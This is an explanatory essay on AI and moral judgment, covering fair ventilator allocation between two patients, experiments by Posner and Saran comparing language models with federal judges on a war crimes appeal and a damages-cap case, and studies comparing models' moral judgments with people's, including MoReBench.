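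People seem to want a lottery when two patients are nearly equal, as in the choice between 15 and 14 years. But Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) found in *Who Gets the Kidney?* that language models choosing between kidney patients rarely chose a coin flip when it was available.

### What Ann and Ben could reasonably accept

One test of reasonable acceptance is to choose a rule without knowing which patient you will be, which the political philosopher John Rawls called choosing behind a "veil of ignorance". Someone with an even chance of being Ann or Ben has a 30 percent chance of surviving under either a lottery or a rule that maximises life-years, because one of the two always gets the ventilator. The same is true of first come, first served if each is equally likely to arrive first. Maximising life-years gives the survivor more years on average, so it seems the best choice.

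But Rawls thought people behind the veil would be cautious and compare the worst positions each rule could put them in. Under a rule that maximises life-years, Ben has no chance. A cautious person would therefore favour the lottery, and the veil alone does not settle the matter.

Veil-of-ignorance reasoning seems to reduce self-interest. In *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues asked people which ventilator policy they would want if they did not know whether they were the younger or the older patient. The question made them more likely to favour saving the younger patient. Older participants changed most, dropping their opposition to favouring the young.

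The patients' ages affect what the hospital can say to Ben. If he is 60 and Ann is 30, he has had the years she would lose. A rule that favours the young also treats everyone alike over a lifetime, since everyone who reaches 60 was once 30. Ben might reasonably accept this. If both are 30 and he has a chronic illness, the hospital's rule puts people like him behind healthier people of the same age throughout their lives, so the hospital needs a different reason.

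A lottery gives the loser a simple reason: he had the same chance as anyone else. *Ethical heuristics for pandemic allocation of ventilators across hospitals* cites the philosopher John Broome, who thinks randomness can bring some fairness to a situation that is bound to be unfair. But Ann could object that the hospital ignored 30 years of her life for the sake of equal treatment.

First come, first served has a practical advantage, because patients seldom arrive at the same moment. If Ben came in an hour before Ann, maximising life-years might require the hospital to take him off the ventilator. Keßler and Krumpal note that taking a patient off a ventilator in this way is unlawful in some European countries. But Ben may have arrived first only because he lives near the hospital or has a car, and those are hardly reasons Ann should have to accept.

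### The case for asking what people could accept

The simplest argument for acceptability is that nobody can show which moral theory is right. In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* (2021), Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane point out that there is no universally accepted ethical theory to program into a machine. Many theories give people equal standing but differ on what this means. Utilitarians count everyone's happiness equally, Kantians appeal to a dignity that everyone shares, and egalitarians want everyone to face equal risks. Officials who have to choose a theory may choose whichever one fits the views they already hold.

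Another argument, which philosophers call public justification, is that people bound by a decision are owed reasons they can accept. Rawls argued that citizens of a free society will always disagree about religion and morality, so they should settle the basic terms of living together using reasons that people with different outlooks can share. He called citizens reasonable if they are willing to propose terms that others could accept as equals, and to keep those terms if the others agree. Rawls was mainly concerned with constitutions and basic justice. A rule about ventilators is much narrower, but in a public hospital it is also an exercise of state power over people who cannot easily go elsewhere.

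The philosopher Iason Gabriel applied this idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He argued that the main task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, rather than to identify the true moral theory and build it into machines.

Public justification does not require everyone's consent. Taebi believes that people exposed to a risk have a moral right to be informed about it and to consent, but accepts that a society could not function if each person could veto every risk that others imposed. Ben can't veto whichever rule the hospital chooses, but he can expect the hospital to explain the rule in terms that do not assume his life matters less than Ann's.

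Acceptability also matters for a practical reason, because rules people reject tend to fail. Awad and colleagues describe how disability groups filed complaints about Alabama's triage protocol, asking the state to make clear whether people with Down's syndrome would get low priority for ventilators. Wilkinson and colleagues report that health officials in Britain apparently rejected a draft scoring system based on age, frailty and other illnesses, and that the NHS never issued official guidance. Staff who find a rule monstrous can also work around it, as some court employees do when they adjust the facts they enter into a risk tool. But opposition may fade once people see how a rule works, so early hostility is not a decisive reason to drop it.

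### The case against relying on approval

Majorities have approved of grave wrongs. In Gallup polls, 4 percent of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people in 1958, 48 percent in 1991 and 94 percent in 2021. A system designed in 1958 to match public opinion would have treated these marriages as wrong. Savulescu and colleagues give older examples, such as the once common beliefs that women should be subordinate and that white people were superior.

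Approval can also be obtained unfairly. Taebi recounts a case in Louisiana in which a company asked communities to nominate sites for a "chemical facility". It did not tell them that the plant would enrich uranium or give them figures for the risks. It consulted communities farther away but not the people who lived closest to the proposed sites. Payments to a community can be fair compensation for a real burden, or a bribe to people too poor to refuse. Some writers have recommended marketing methods to help introduce new technologies. Taebi thinks this replaces the question of why people reject a technology with the question of how to make them accept it.

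People's answers also depend on how researchers put the question. *Explicit discrimination and ingroup favoritism, but no implicit biases* found that people tended to leave a ventilator with whoever already had it, even when this was the kind of patient they favoured less when neither patient had it yet. Many people think that taking treatment away is worse than not giving it, so this is not necessarily a bias. But the hospital might get a different answer by asking who should keep the ventilator than by asking who should receive it.

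Most of these problems apply more to acceptance than to acceptability. The Louisiana communities lacked good information, so their agreement does not show that they could reasonably have accepted the plant. A ban on interracial marriage also fails the test of acceptability, however popular it is, because the couples it affects have strong reasons to reject it.

A deeper problem for acceptability is deciding whose refusals are reasonable. Suppose Ben rejects a rule that maximises life-years. A utilitarian may call him selfish, while an egalitarian may say he is only asking for an equal chance. If a moral theory decides which of them is right, acceptability depends on the kind of theory it was meant to avoid. Defenders of acceptability can reply that some tests require much less than a full theory, such as whether Ben was told the truth and whether he would have accepted the rule before he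 knew his prognosis. Those tests would rule out many bad policies, but they might allow both the lottery and the maximising rule.

Better consultation cannot close the gap either. *Beyond social acceptance in wicked problems* studied three projects that turned used water into drinking water, and concluded that even an ideal strategy for public participation would not be enough to ensure ethical acceptability. Some people affected by a decision may also be unable to take part. Taebi's main example is nuclear waste, which will remain dangerous to people not yet born.

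### Wide reflective equilibrium

Wide reflective equilibrium is a method for bringing moral theory and people's judgments together. Rawls introduced it and the philosopher Norman Daniels developed it. Taebi describes it as working on three levels: considered judgments about particular cases at the bottom, principles that can guide decisions in the middle, and moral theories at the top. People move back and forth between the levels, revising whatever fits badly, until all three support one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that the method is "wide" because people have to consider rival views and the relevant philosophical arguments, not just make their existing beliefs consistent.

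In the ventilator case, the hospital would start by collecting people's judgments and setting aside any made in haste, in ignorance or out of self-interest. Suppose three remain: Ann should be treated before Ben, a patient who would gain 15 years and one who would gain 14 should draw lots, and disability should not lower anyone's priority.

The next step is to look for a principle that explains these judgments. "Maximise life-years" explains the choice of Ann but not the lottery, and it would count against people whose disabilities shorten their lives.

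The hospital then considers moral theories and relevant facts. An egalitarian could defend the lottery because one extra year is too small a reason to deny someone an equal chance. A utilitarian could defend it because doctors can't really tell 14 years from 15. The egalitarian explanation is better, since most people in Wilkinson and colleagues' survey still wanted to toss a coin in cases that assumed the predictions were accurate.

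This suggests a new principle. The hospital would ignore any years lost to disability and draw lots unless one patient would gain at least ten years more than the other. The hospital has to test this principle on further cases. Suppose that Cara, Dan and Eve, none of them disabled, would gain 50, 43 and 36 years. Cara ties with Dan, and Dan ties with Eve, but Cara beats Eve. The principle does not determine whether Eve should be in the draw.

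A weighted lottery would avoid this problem by giving each patient a chance of treatment proportional to the years they would gain. Patients who would gain 15 and 14 years would have nearly equal chances, 52 and 48 percent, while Ann would have a 71 percent chance and Ben 29 percent. (Pennsylvania endorsed a weighted lottery for scarce COVID-19 drugs, though with different weights.) But anyone who was sure that Ann should be treated first must now give up either that judgment or the weighted lottery. The process continues until nobody sees a need for more changes.

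Taebi does not expect complete agreement and suggests getting as close to it as possible. For nuclear waste, he proposes that people answer every question as if the waste were coming to their own community. The hospital could likewise ask everyone to answer as if they were Ben. Taebi admits that this may produce very cautious answers, but thinks any agreement reached this way would be fair to everyone.

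Rawls's method was mainly for one person's beliefs. Savulescu and colleagues adapt it to public policy. In their version, officials and citizens test the public's judgments against several theories, and a judgment gets more weight the more theories support it. Utilitarianism supports treating Ann, and theories based on the veil of ignorance probably do too, but strict egalitarianism does not. Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no set method for cases in which only some theories support a popular judgment. How to collect the judgments of large numbers of people is a separate problem.

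The philosopher Peter Singer criticizes this method because he thinks our judgments about particular cases probably come from abandoned religions, distorted views of sex, and customs that helped groups survive long ago. In his view, "it would be best to forget all about our particular moral judgments". Savulescu and colleagues reply that moral theories also rest on intuitions, usually those of a few philosophers, who have biases too. They argue that ignoring the public would replace the tyranny of the majority with "the tyranny of the unusual few". Their reply shows that Singer's alternative has a similar weakness, but not that the public's judgments are reliable.

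A more general criticism is that beliefs can fit together perfectly and still be false. A slave-owning society could have made its judgments, principles and theories consistent with one another, especially if it ignored the views of the slaves. Wide reflective equilibrium offers some protection because it requires people to consider opposing arguments, but only if they take those arguments seriously. People who start with different judgments may also reach different conclusions. Taebi accepts this but still thinks the method is useful, because it can show why people disagree.

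### Moral truth and moral uncertainty

How much the gap between correctness and acceptability matters depends partly on what morality is. Moral realists hold that moral truth does not depend on what anyone believes, so the gap is always possible. On this view, treating Ann could be wrong even if every informed and reasonable person accepted it. Acceptability may still be evidence of moral truth, or a condition for using power legitimately.

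Constructivists hold that moral truths are whatever people would agree to under suitable conditions, such as those behind the veil of ignorance. If a rule counts as acceptable only when people would agree to it under those same conditions, an acceptable rule is also a correct one. What people currently approve of may still be wrong, because they rarely judge under such conditions.

Relativists think that moral claims are true only relative to the standards of a society or group. In Thomas and colleagues' survey, average agreement with the vaccine lottery was 62 out of 100 in India and 21 in Chile. If these answers reflect the two countries' deeper standards, a relativist could say the lottery is right in India and wrong in Chile. Poll results can still conflict with a society's own standards, as when people who believe in equal treatment approve of a rule because they don't know whom it excludes.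 But relativists find it hard to criticise a society whose standards are consistently cruel, except by the standards of another society.

Someone who is unsure which theory is right may try to give each of them some weight. The best-known method is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. A person's credence in a theory is how confident they are that it is true, from 0 to 1. *Accounting for Context* (2026) defines an option's expected choiceworthiness as an average of the values that the theories give it, weighted by these credences:

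*expected choiceworthiness = sum of (credence in each theory × the value that theory gives the option)*

Suppose the hospital has a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in egalitarianism. Under utilitarianism, treating Ann has a value of 30, the average number of years gained, and the lottery has a value of 21. Under egalitarianism, treating Ann has a value of 0 and the lottery has a value of 10. Treating Ann then scores 18 (0.6 × 30) and the lottery scores 16.6 (0.6 × 21 + 0.4 × 10), so Ann gets the ventilator. But if the lottery has a value of 20 under egalitarianism, it scores 20.6, so the hospital holds the lottery instead.

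The result therefore depends on how many years of life an equal chance is worth, which neither theory specifies. A theory that assigns very large values can also determine the decision even when credence in it is low. If the lottery's value under egalitarianism were 1,000, a credence of only 0.01 in egalitarianism would be enough for the lottery to be chosen.

In *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty*, Van de Poel (2025) rejects the method for decisions that impose risks on other people. He argues that the values of different theories cannot be compared and that the resulting decisions are hard to justify to the people they affect. Ben might understand a utilitarian's reasons or an egalitarian's, but he would learn little from hearing that the hospital was 60 percent utilitarian.

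Some alternatives avoid comparing the theories' values. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) lets people rank moral theories, so that a machine uses a lower-ranked theory only when the higher ones leave options tied. If people ranked utilitarianism above egalitarianism, the machine would treat Ann. It would hold a lottery only when two patients would gain exactly the same, so it would choose a patient who would gain 15 years over one who would gain 14, a case where most of the British respondents wanted to toss a coin. If people rank the theories equally, the machine needs another method.

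Van de Poel also rejects following one's favourite theory, ignoring the uncertainty, and using decision rules that avoid trade-offs between theories. He prefers an approach based on deliberation and coherence, similar to wide reflective equilibrium. Such deliberation is slow, so a hospital would have to finish it before a ventilator shortage.

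## Court experiments: following the law and doing justice

Judges usually have to apply rules that other people wrote, whereas a hospital can choose its own rule for a shortage, so courts are a good place to compare a correctly applied rule with a fair result. Legal formalists think judges should decide by the legal rule alone. Legal realists think judges also respond to justice, policy and the circumstances of the case, whatever reasons they give in their written opinions. Many realists think this is often good, because a rule without exceptions will sometimes produce results that hardly anyone would defend.

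In two papers, the law professor Eric Posner and Shivam Saran tested which of these descriptions fits language models. They gave models invented cases that other researchers had given to American federal judges. Those researchers had varied the law and the people in each case separately, so we can see which of the two affected the verdict.

### A general accused of aiding war crimes

The first case comes from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Momčilo Perišić, the most senior officer in the Yugoslav army, had supplied weapons and personnel to Bosnian Serb forces that were killing civilians, and the trial court convicted him of aiding and abetting their crimes. As Coco and Gal recount, the appeal judges acquitted him in February 2013. They held that a defendant far from the crimes could be guilty only if he had "specifically directed" his help towards them. Eleven months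 later, another panel of judges at the same court rejected that requirement.

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) ran an experiment in which they asked federal judges to decide the appeal in under an hour. They replaced Perišić with one of two fictional generals. Ante Horvat, a Croat, regretted the bloodshed and later became vice-chairman of a reconciliation commission. Borislav Vuković, a Serb, told the court his only regret was that too few of Serbia's enemies had died. These details have no bearing on whether the general had aided the crimes.

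Each judge also received one of two earlier rulings by the appeals court. One rejected the specific-direction requirement, which favoured upholding the conviction. The other mentioned the requirement as part of the law, which favoured acquittal. Both sides agreed that the general had not specifically directed his help at the crimes, so the verdict depended on whether the law required this.

The judges upheld Vuković's conviction 45 percentage points more often than Horvat's, while the earlier ruling, or precedent, had no detectable effect. Law professors had predicted that precedent would matter more than the defendant. Three judges seem to have entered the opposite verdict from the one they argued for, and correcting for this reduces the gap to about 35 points. Spamann and Klöhn (2024) gave the case to 91 law students in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*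 and found that precedent affected the students' verdicts but sympathy did not.

In *Judge AI* (2026), Posner and Saran gave each of the four versions of the case 25 times to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, and compared its 100 decisions with those of 31 judges. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction. Most of the percentages are approximate because they are calculated from the differences and regression results in the paper.

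| Defendant | Precedent favours | Judges | Law students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | Conviction | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Sympathetic | Acquittal | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Unsympathetic | Conviction | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Unsympathetic | Acquittal | 88% | 61% | 72% |

The largest difference is in the top row, where sympathy and precedent favour opposite outcomes. GPT-4o upheld Horvat's conviction in all 25 runs, while only 40 percent of the judges did. But only about ten judges received this version, so one judge changing sides would move the figure by about ten percentage points. The judges were twice as likely to uphold Horvat's conviction when precedent favoured acquittal as when it favoured conviction, which is hard to explain on any theory and may be due to chance.

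Posner and Saran describe GPT-4o as a competent formalist. It responded to precedent and not to sympathy, but its response to precedent was modest. It upheld 98 percent of convictions when precedent favoured conviction and 76 percent when precedent favoured acquittal. The students' share fell further, from about 92 percent to 60. One possible reason for GPT-4o's smaller drop is that appeal courts uphold most decisions, so its training texts may have inclined it to do the same.

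It is also unclear how closely a good judge would have followed these precedents. The experiment's *Online Appendix* shows that Spamann himself described them to law professors as "dicta or distinguishable". Dicta are remarks that a court did not need for its decision and that later judges may disregard. Several judges upheld the conviction despite the ruling that favoured acquittal, explaining that the ruling had mentioned specific direction only in passing. A formalist could accept that argument. IRMCT's *Specific direction*, an entry in the court's case-law database, records that the tribunal's own judges also disagreed about the requirement. A judge who departed from the precedent may therefore still have been following the law.

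The effect of sympathy is harder to defend. In their written reasons, the judges cited precedent, the statute and sometimes policy, but said almost nothing about the general's character. One judge mentioned Horvat's remorse but still upheld his conviction. It is also uncertain whether remorse made the difference, because the two generals had different nationalities. The agreed facts describe Horvat meeting NATO officers to help enforce a no-fly zone against the Serbs, so some American judges may have favoured him as an ally.

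A larger study suggests that the original gap was exaggerated. *Are There Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging* (Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues, 2020) covers 299 judges from seven countries, including the American group. Judges upheld the unsympathetic general's conviction nine percentage points more often, a difference that could be due to chance. Precedent moved their decisions by only five or six points, even when it was a disguised version of the Perišić ruling itself, with the same facts. The finding that precedent has a weak effect therefore seems more reliable than the finding that sympathy has a strong one.

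The judges also worked under unusual conditions, with no clerks and no colleagues to argue with. The trial judgment alone ran to about 164,000 words, and one judge wrote that there was "not sufficient time to form a judgment." GPT-4o had no time limit, but it could not take in the whole file either, so Posner and Saran had it summarise the trial judgment and the precedent first. The experiment therefore compares a model with a hurried judge working alone, which is a weaker baseline than a real appeal court.

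### Attempts to make a model decide like a judge

Posner and Saran tried several ways of getting GPT-4o to decide as the judges had. First they asked it to predict how 25 judges would vote. It forecast 18 votes to uphold the conviction in three versions of the case and 17 in the fourth, so the forecast hardly depended on the precedent or the defendant.

Next they told the model that real judges often consider sympathy, and that it should too. Its opinions now mentioned Horvat's work for reconciliation but treated it as irrelevant to his guilt. The instruction made the verdicts somewhat more like the judges', but only because precedent stopped having an effect.

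They also had the model read *The Case of the Speluncean Explorers*, a 1949 story by the legal philosopher Lon Fuller. Trapped explorers kill and eat one of their group, and five fictional judges with different philosophies disagree about whether the survivors are guilty of murder. GPT-4o predicted that two of these judges would uphold Horvat's conviction, two would reverse it and one would not decide. But when Posner and Saran told it to decide Horvat's case itself using each philosophy, it upheld the conviction every time. When told to be a legal realist, it defended the precedent with the kinds of moral and policy arguments that a realist judge might have used to depart from it.

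The defendant's character affected the model's decisions under only one prompt, in which the model took the role of a legal scholar assessing the trial court. It was then more likely to agree with the sympathetic general's conviction than with the unsympathetic one's. Posner and Saran count this as a step towards the human judges, but the effect they describe ran in the opposite direction, since the judges had been easier on the sympathetic general.

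They suspect that GPT-4o learned the "official story" of judging, in which judges apply clear rules and have little discretion. That story dominates textbooks and published opinions, which make up much of the material about courts that a model can learn from. Judges rarely write down the other things that influence them, so further training on their opinions might not help. Developers may also have trained the model to respect the law, which would have a similar effect.

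The paper then repeats the original test on six newer models. On average, five were closer to the students than to the judges, but some were far from both. The verdicts of Google's Gemini 3 Pro differed from the students' by 33 points on average and from the judges' by about 60. A model that upheld the conviction whenever precedent favoured it and never otherwise would show roughly the same gaps. Such a model would be treating a passing remark as settled law, which many lawyers would consider a mistake.

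A few of the newer models did respond to sympathy, though not consistently. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o may have missed the relevant details because it worked from summaries. This is doubtful, because those details were only in the agreed facts and the lawyers' briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

### A car accident and a cap on damages

Critics of the first paper objected that a war crimes appeal is not typical of a judge's work. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) therefore used a car accident case from an experiment in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022). In that experiment, 61 federal judges each had 50 minutes to decide the case.

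A woman is severely injured in an accident while a friend is driving, and a court values her pain, disfigurement and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Under Nebraska law, the driver owes the full amount. Under Kansas law at the time, a cap reduces it to $250,000. The accident happened in one of these states, and both friends lived in the other. The driver has since moved to a third state, Wyoming or South Dakota, where the case is heard. The judge only has to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applies.

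Wyoming has a rule that the judge applies the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota has a standard, which leaves more to the judge's discretion. The judge applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. The experimenters took this to mean the state where both friends lived at the time of the accident. They also varied whether the driver or the passenger was more sympathetic, using details such as whether someone was a paramedic or a drug dealer. This made eight versions of the case.

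In all 200 runs, 25 for each version, GPT-5, a newer OpenAI model, gave the answer that the experimenters had designated as correct. The judges gave that answer 52 percent of the time. Neither the judges nor the model favoured the more sympathetic party. The next table combines the versions that differ only in sympathy.

| Court | Accident in | Friends lived in | Designated answer | Judges who gave it |
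|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Nebraska | Kansas | Nebraska, no cap | 7 of 8 |
| Wyoming | Kansas | Nebraska | Kansas, cap | 3 of 5 |
| South Dakota | Nebraska | Kansas | Kansas, cap | 6 of 23 |
| South Dakota | Kansas | Nebraska | Nebraska, no cap | 16 of 25 |

Posner and Saran's regression implies a higher figure for the judges, 61 percent. It scores each designated answer as +1 and each other answer as −1, and the judges' average comes out at 0.22. Converting this back to a share gives:

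*0.5 + 0.22 ÷ 2 = 0.61*

The 52 percent and 61 percent figures differ because 48 judges received a South Dakota version and only 13 received a Wyoming one. The judges gave the designated answer 46 percent of the time in South Dakota and 77 percent in Wyoming. The 52 percent figure counts every judge equally, so it is closer to the South Dakota rate. The 61 percent figure comes from a regression that gives the eight versions equal weight, so the 13 Wyoming judges count for as much as the other 48. It estimates how often the judges would have given the designated answer if the versions had been evenly distributed.

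### Why the judges avoided the cap

The designated answer required the cap for 28 of the 61 judges (46 percent), but only 19 (31 percent) applied it. Posner and Saran suggest that the judges may have found the cap unjust. They had read a gruesome description of the injuries, and a cap leaves the worst-injured victims with the largest uncompensated losses. Someone who thinks victims deserve full compensation will think so even when the victim is unpleasant, so this motive is different from liking the passenger.

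An aversion to caps would also explain why the judges did worst in the third row of the table. A judge who wants to avoid the cap in Wyoming has to break a clear rule, whereas in South Dakota the same judge can appeal to a flexible test. But the study was too small to show that the judges were averse to caps. The overall percentages also hide the fact that the designated answer made almost no difference to whether a judge applied the cap. Across both courts, 9 of the 28 judges who should have applied it did so (32 percent), as did 10 of the 33 who should not have (30 percent). Dislike of caps could explain the 19 judges who wrongly avoided the cap, but not the 10 who wrongly applied it.

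Many of the judges seem to have been confused. The South Dakota test looks at where people lived when the accident happened. Of the 17 judges there who wrongly chose Nebraska law, 9 counted the driver's later move and concluded that the friends lived in different states. None of the 17 mentioned the cap. Their mistake avoided the cap, but 5 of the 9 judges who wrongly chose Kansas law made the same mistake and ended up applying the cap, so a wish to avoid it can't fully explain the error. The best evidence of a deliberate choice comes from Wyoming, where two judges openly avoided the cap by invoking a public policy exception.

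Some of these answers may not have been wrong. Besides where people live, the South Dakota test considers where the injury happened, where the careless driving happened and where the relationship between the parties was centred. One judge chose Kansas law because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment were all in Kansas. That opinion also got a fact about the driver wrong, but the test seems to allow its general approach. Posner and Saran doubt that the test permits only one answer. If it permits either answer, the clear comparison is in Wyoming, where GPT-5 was right every time and 10 of 13 judges were right.

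Several other models also avoided the cap, including GPT-4o, which followed the designated law in 90 percent of runs. A third of its wrong answers in South Dakota gave Nebraska's lack of a cap as a reason. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout showed a similar pattern and scored 75 and 50 percent. Their training texts may include the common view that caps are unfair. Gemini 3 Pro, like GPT-5, scored 100 percent and showed no tendency to avoid the cap.

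GPT-4.1 also scored 50 percent, but for a different reason. In every run, it applied the law of the state where the friends lived, which was always right in South Dakota and always wrong in Wyoming. Running one model 200 times is therefore more like asking one judge the same question repeatedly than asking 200 judges. The runs show how stable the model's answer is but provide little evidence about other models or other cases. Even that stability can be limited, since 24 of the 100 verdicts changed when Posner and Saran repeated the war crimes runs with GPT-4o on the same settings. OpenAI has since released more capable models than GPT-4o and GPT-5, and the results may not apply to them.

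### Whether the judges were wrong

A formalist will see the judges' departures as errors. A driver protected by the Kansas cap could owe another $500,000 depending on which judge heard the case. If the judge's real reason is a dislike of caps, but the judge writes only about where people lived, the driver cannot challenge that reason on appeal. Legislators who voted for the cap could also complain that judges had overridden their decision without saying so.

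A realist can reply that such departures keep the law tolerable. Posner and Saran point out that judges who adapt statutes to real disputes can avoid absurd or unpopular outcomes, which helps maintain public confidence in the courts. They accept that a formula may do better where the law names one measurable aim, such as reducing the risk of flight in New York bail decisions, but few important disputes are like that. The history of damage caps gives the realist some support. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down such caps. The Kansas court did so in 2019, after the experiment, holding that the cap violated the right to a jury trial.

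But that court ruled openly, so lawyers could criticise its decision and other injured people could use it. A judge who quietly chooses Nebraska law helps one passenger and leaves the cap in place for everyone else. The realist defence also covers only departures that serve some moral purpose. It might justify the two Wyoming judges, but not those who forgot when the driver had moved. It also does not easily justify acquitting Horvat because he was sorry, since remorse is normally a reason for a shorter sentence. Members of the public were not asked in either experiment which verdicts they found fair, so the claim that these departures make the law more acceptable remains untested.

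Posner and Saran are unsure who decided better, and doubt that anyone can know, because there is no objective standard for the comparison. In their first paper, they lean towards the judges. They argue that GPT-4o decided like the law students, so anyone who thinks it was the better judge must also think that students are better judges than professionals. This argument is weaker than it looks, because students may be better at applying an unfamiliar rule in under an hour and still be worse at most of a judge's work, such as deciding which witnesses to believe. In their second paper, they leave open whether models, as they follow the law more strictly, are becoming better or worse than human judges.

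They suggest that AI might settle low-stakes disputes in which the rules are mechanical and people broadly agree that courts should apply them mechanically, with human judges able to review the results. They add that such agreement can break down, so people should keep ultimate control.

A developer could instead try to build a model that copies human judges completely. Things like sympathy would have to influence its decisions, while its opinions cited only statutes and precedents. Posner and Saran find it hard to imagine a democracy accepting such a judge. Legislators could make this concealment unnecessary by writing the exception into the law, for example by lifting the cap for the most severe injuries. A model that followed the law strictly would then award the passenger the full $750,000. This works only for injustices that legislators foresee and are willing to correct, and judges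 are often the first to encounter the others.

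## How language models' moral judgments compare with people's

In the court experiments, researchers could compare a verdict with an answer they had chosen in advance. Most moral questions have no agreed answer, so researchers comparing language models with people must score the judgments another way. They use three main methods, each of which measures a different kind of "better".

Researchers can show readers one answer by a model and one by a person, and ask which they prefer. This measures how good the answers seem, which is a form of social acceptance. Researchers can also check how often a model agrees with most people, which measures acceptance of the verdict instead of the explanation. Having experts grade the reasoning comes closest to measuring correctness, although the experts usually mark whether an answer considers the right things without judging its verdict.

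### Readers' ratings

A computer passes a moral Turing test if people cannot tell its answers to moral questions from a person's. A computer could fail because its answers were noticeably better than a person's, so philosophers also proposed a comparative version, in which judges choose the better answer. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) tried both versions on GPT-4, then OpenAI's most powerful model.

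Researchers asked 68 students in an introductory philosophy course to explain why ten acts were or were not wrong. Five of the acts were harmful, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, and five only broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. For each act, the researchers paired the best student answer with GPT-4's first answer. Then 286 American adults, recruited to resemble the population, compared the two answers in each pair on ten qualities. Nobody had told them that a computer wrote any of the answers, and only seven guessed it.

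These readers preferred GPT-4 on seven of the ten qualities, including fairness, trustworthiness and virtue. They had no clear preference on compassion, emotion or bias. The overall effect was large by the usual convention (r = 0.64), but r reflects how reliably readers leaned towards GPT-4 and is a poor measure of how strongly they did. Each reader's score for a quality could run from −10, for choosing GPT-4 in every pair, to +10, for always choosing the student. When asked which answer they agreed with more, readers averaged −2.1, which is about the score of someone who sided with GPT-4 in six pairs and with the student in four.

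The researchers then revealed that a computer had written one answer in each pair. About 80 percent of the readers identified the computer's answer more than half the time, so GPT-4 failed the original test, though it passed the comparative one. Most readers said the answers differed in word choice and length, and GPT-4's were about a quarter longer. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes GPT-4's higher ratings to its style.

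The test also hardly required deciding what was right or wrong. Almost everyone already agrees that armed robbery is wrong, so readers were mainly comparing explanations. At most, the test shows that ordinary readers thought GPT-4 explained some fairly easy judgments better than good first-year students did.

In 2025 Danica Dillion and colleagues published a study comparing GPT-4o with a much stronger human baseline: Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes "The Ethicist" advice column in *The New York Times*. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice from both on 50 dilemmas. The raters found GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, and about equally nuanced. In an earlier study by the same team, people also preferred a GPT model's explanations to those of ordinary participants,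 but only slightly.

Readers send the column problems that are hard to settle, so GPT-4o had to take a position. But "more correct" means only that more raters thought the advice was correct. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that such results should be treated with some skepticism because the questions put to the column are so difficult. If experts disagree about a dilemma, a high rating from 900 members of the public can't establish which advice was right, though it does suggest that many people would be content to take advice from a model.

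### Agreement with the majority

*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that tested language models' moral competence. Three quarters of them compared the models' verdicts with a reference answer, which often came from online workers.

How close a model seems to public opinion depends on the statistic used. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a test in which two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and an older one, predicted how 940 people would rate 60 situations. The predictions correlated highly with people's ratings but clearly differed from them in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to overestimate people's ratings of good and neutral acts and underestimate their ratings of bad ones.

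Correlation can hide this because it measures only whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together. Suppose people rate three acts 3, 5 and 7 out of 10, and a model rates them 1, 5 and 9. The correlation is perfect, but the model is harsher about the worst act, which would matter if an office used the model to set penalties. *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) found a similar pattern in dilemmas about self-driving cars. The models broadly shared people's preferences, such as saving more lives, but tended to apply them more uncompromisingly.

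Even perfect agreement with the majority might not be desirable, as the old polls on interracial marriage show. Snoswell and colleagues add that a majority's judgments can contradict one another, even if each person's judgments are consistent. Imagine three people considering a benefit claim:

| | Did the claimant lie? | Should anyone who lies lose the benefit? | Should this claimant lose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
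| First person | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second person | Yes | No | No |
| Third person | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If a model gave the majority's answer to every question, its answers would be that the claimant lied, that liars should lose the benefit, and that this claimant should keep it.

Snoswell and colleagues think researchers should instead ask whether a model is reasonable, as people ask of one another when they disagree. They call a decision-maker reasonable if it reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, gives adequate reasons for them, treats similar cases alike, and makes understandable mistakes. This standard is close to social acceptability. Only ten of the 69 papers tested whether verdicts were within an acceptable range, perhaps because the test requires someone to decide where that range ends.

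### Expert grading of the reasoning

*MoReBench* (2025), by Chiu and colleagues, is the largest attempt to grade models' moral reasoning. It contains 1,000 dilemmas, each with its own marking scheme. In some, a person wants advice, such as whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend has cooked. In others, an AI system must itself decide what to do, such as whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

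The team recruited 53 people with a doctorate or professional experience related to moral philosophy. They wrote about 23,000 criteria, each naming something that good reasoning should include or avoid, with a weight from 1 to 3. A response satisfies a criterion if it includes what it should or avoids what it shouldn't. In essence, the score is:

*score = weight of the criteria satisfied ÷ total weight of all criteria*

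Suppose a scoring scheme gives 3 points for including a vital consideration, 2 for including a lesser one, and 3 for avoiding a harmful suggestion. A response that misses only the lesser consideration earns 6 of the 8 points, or 75 percent.

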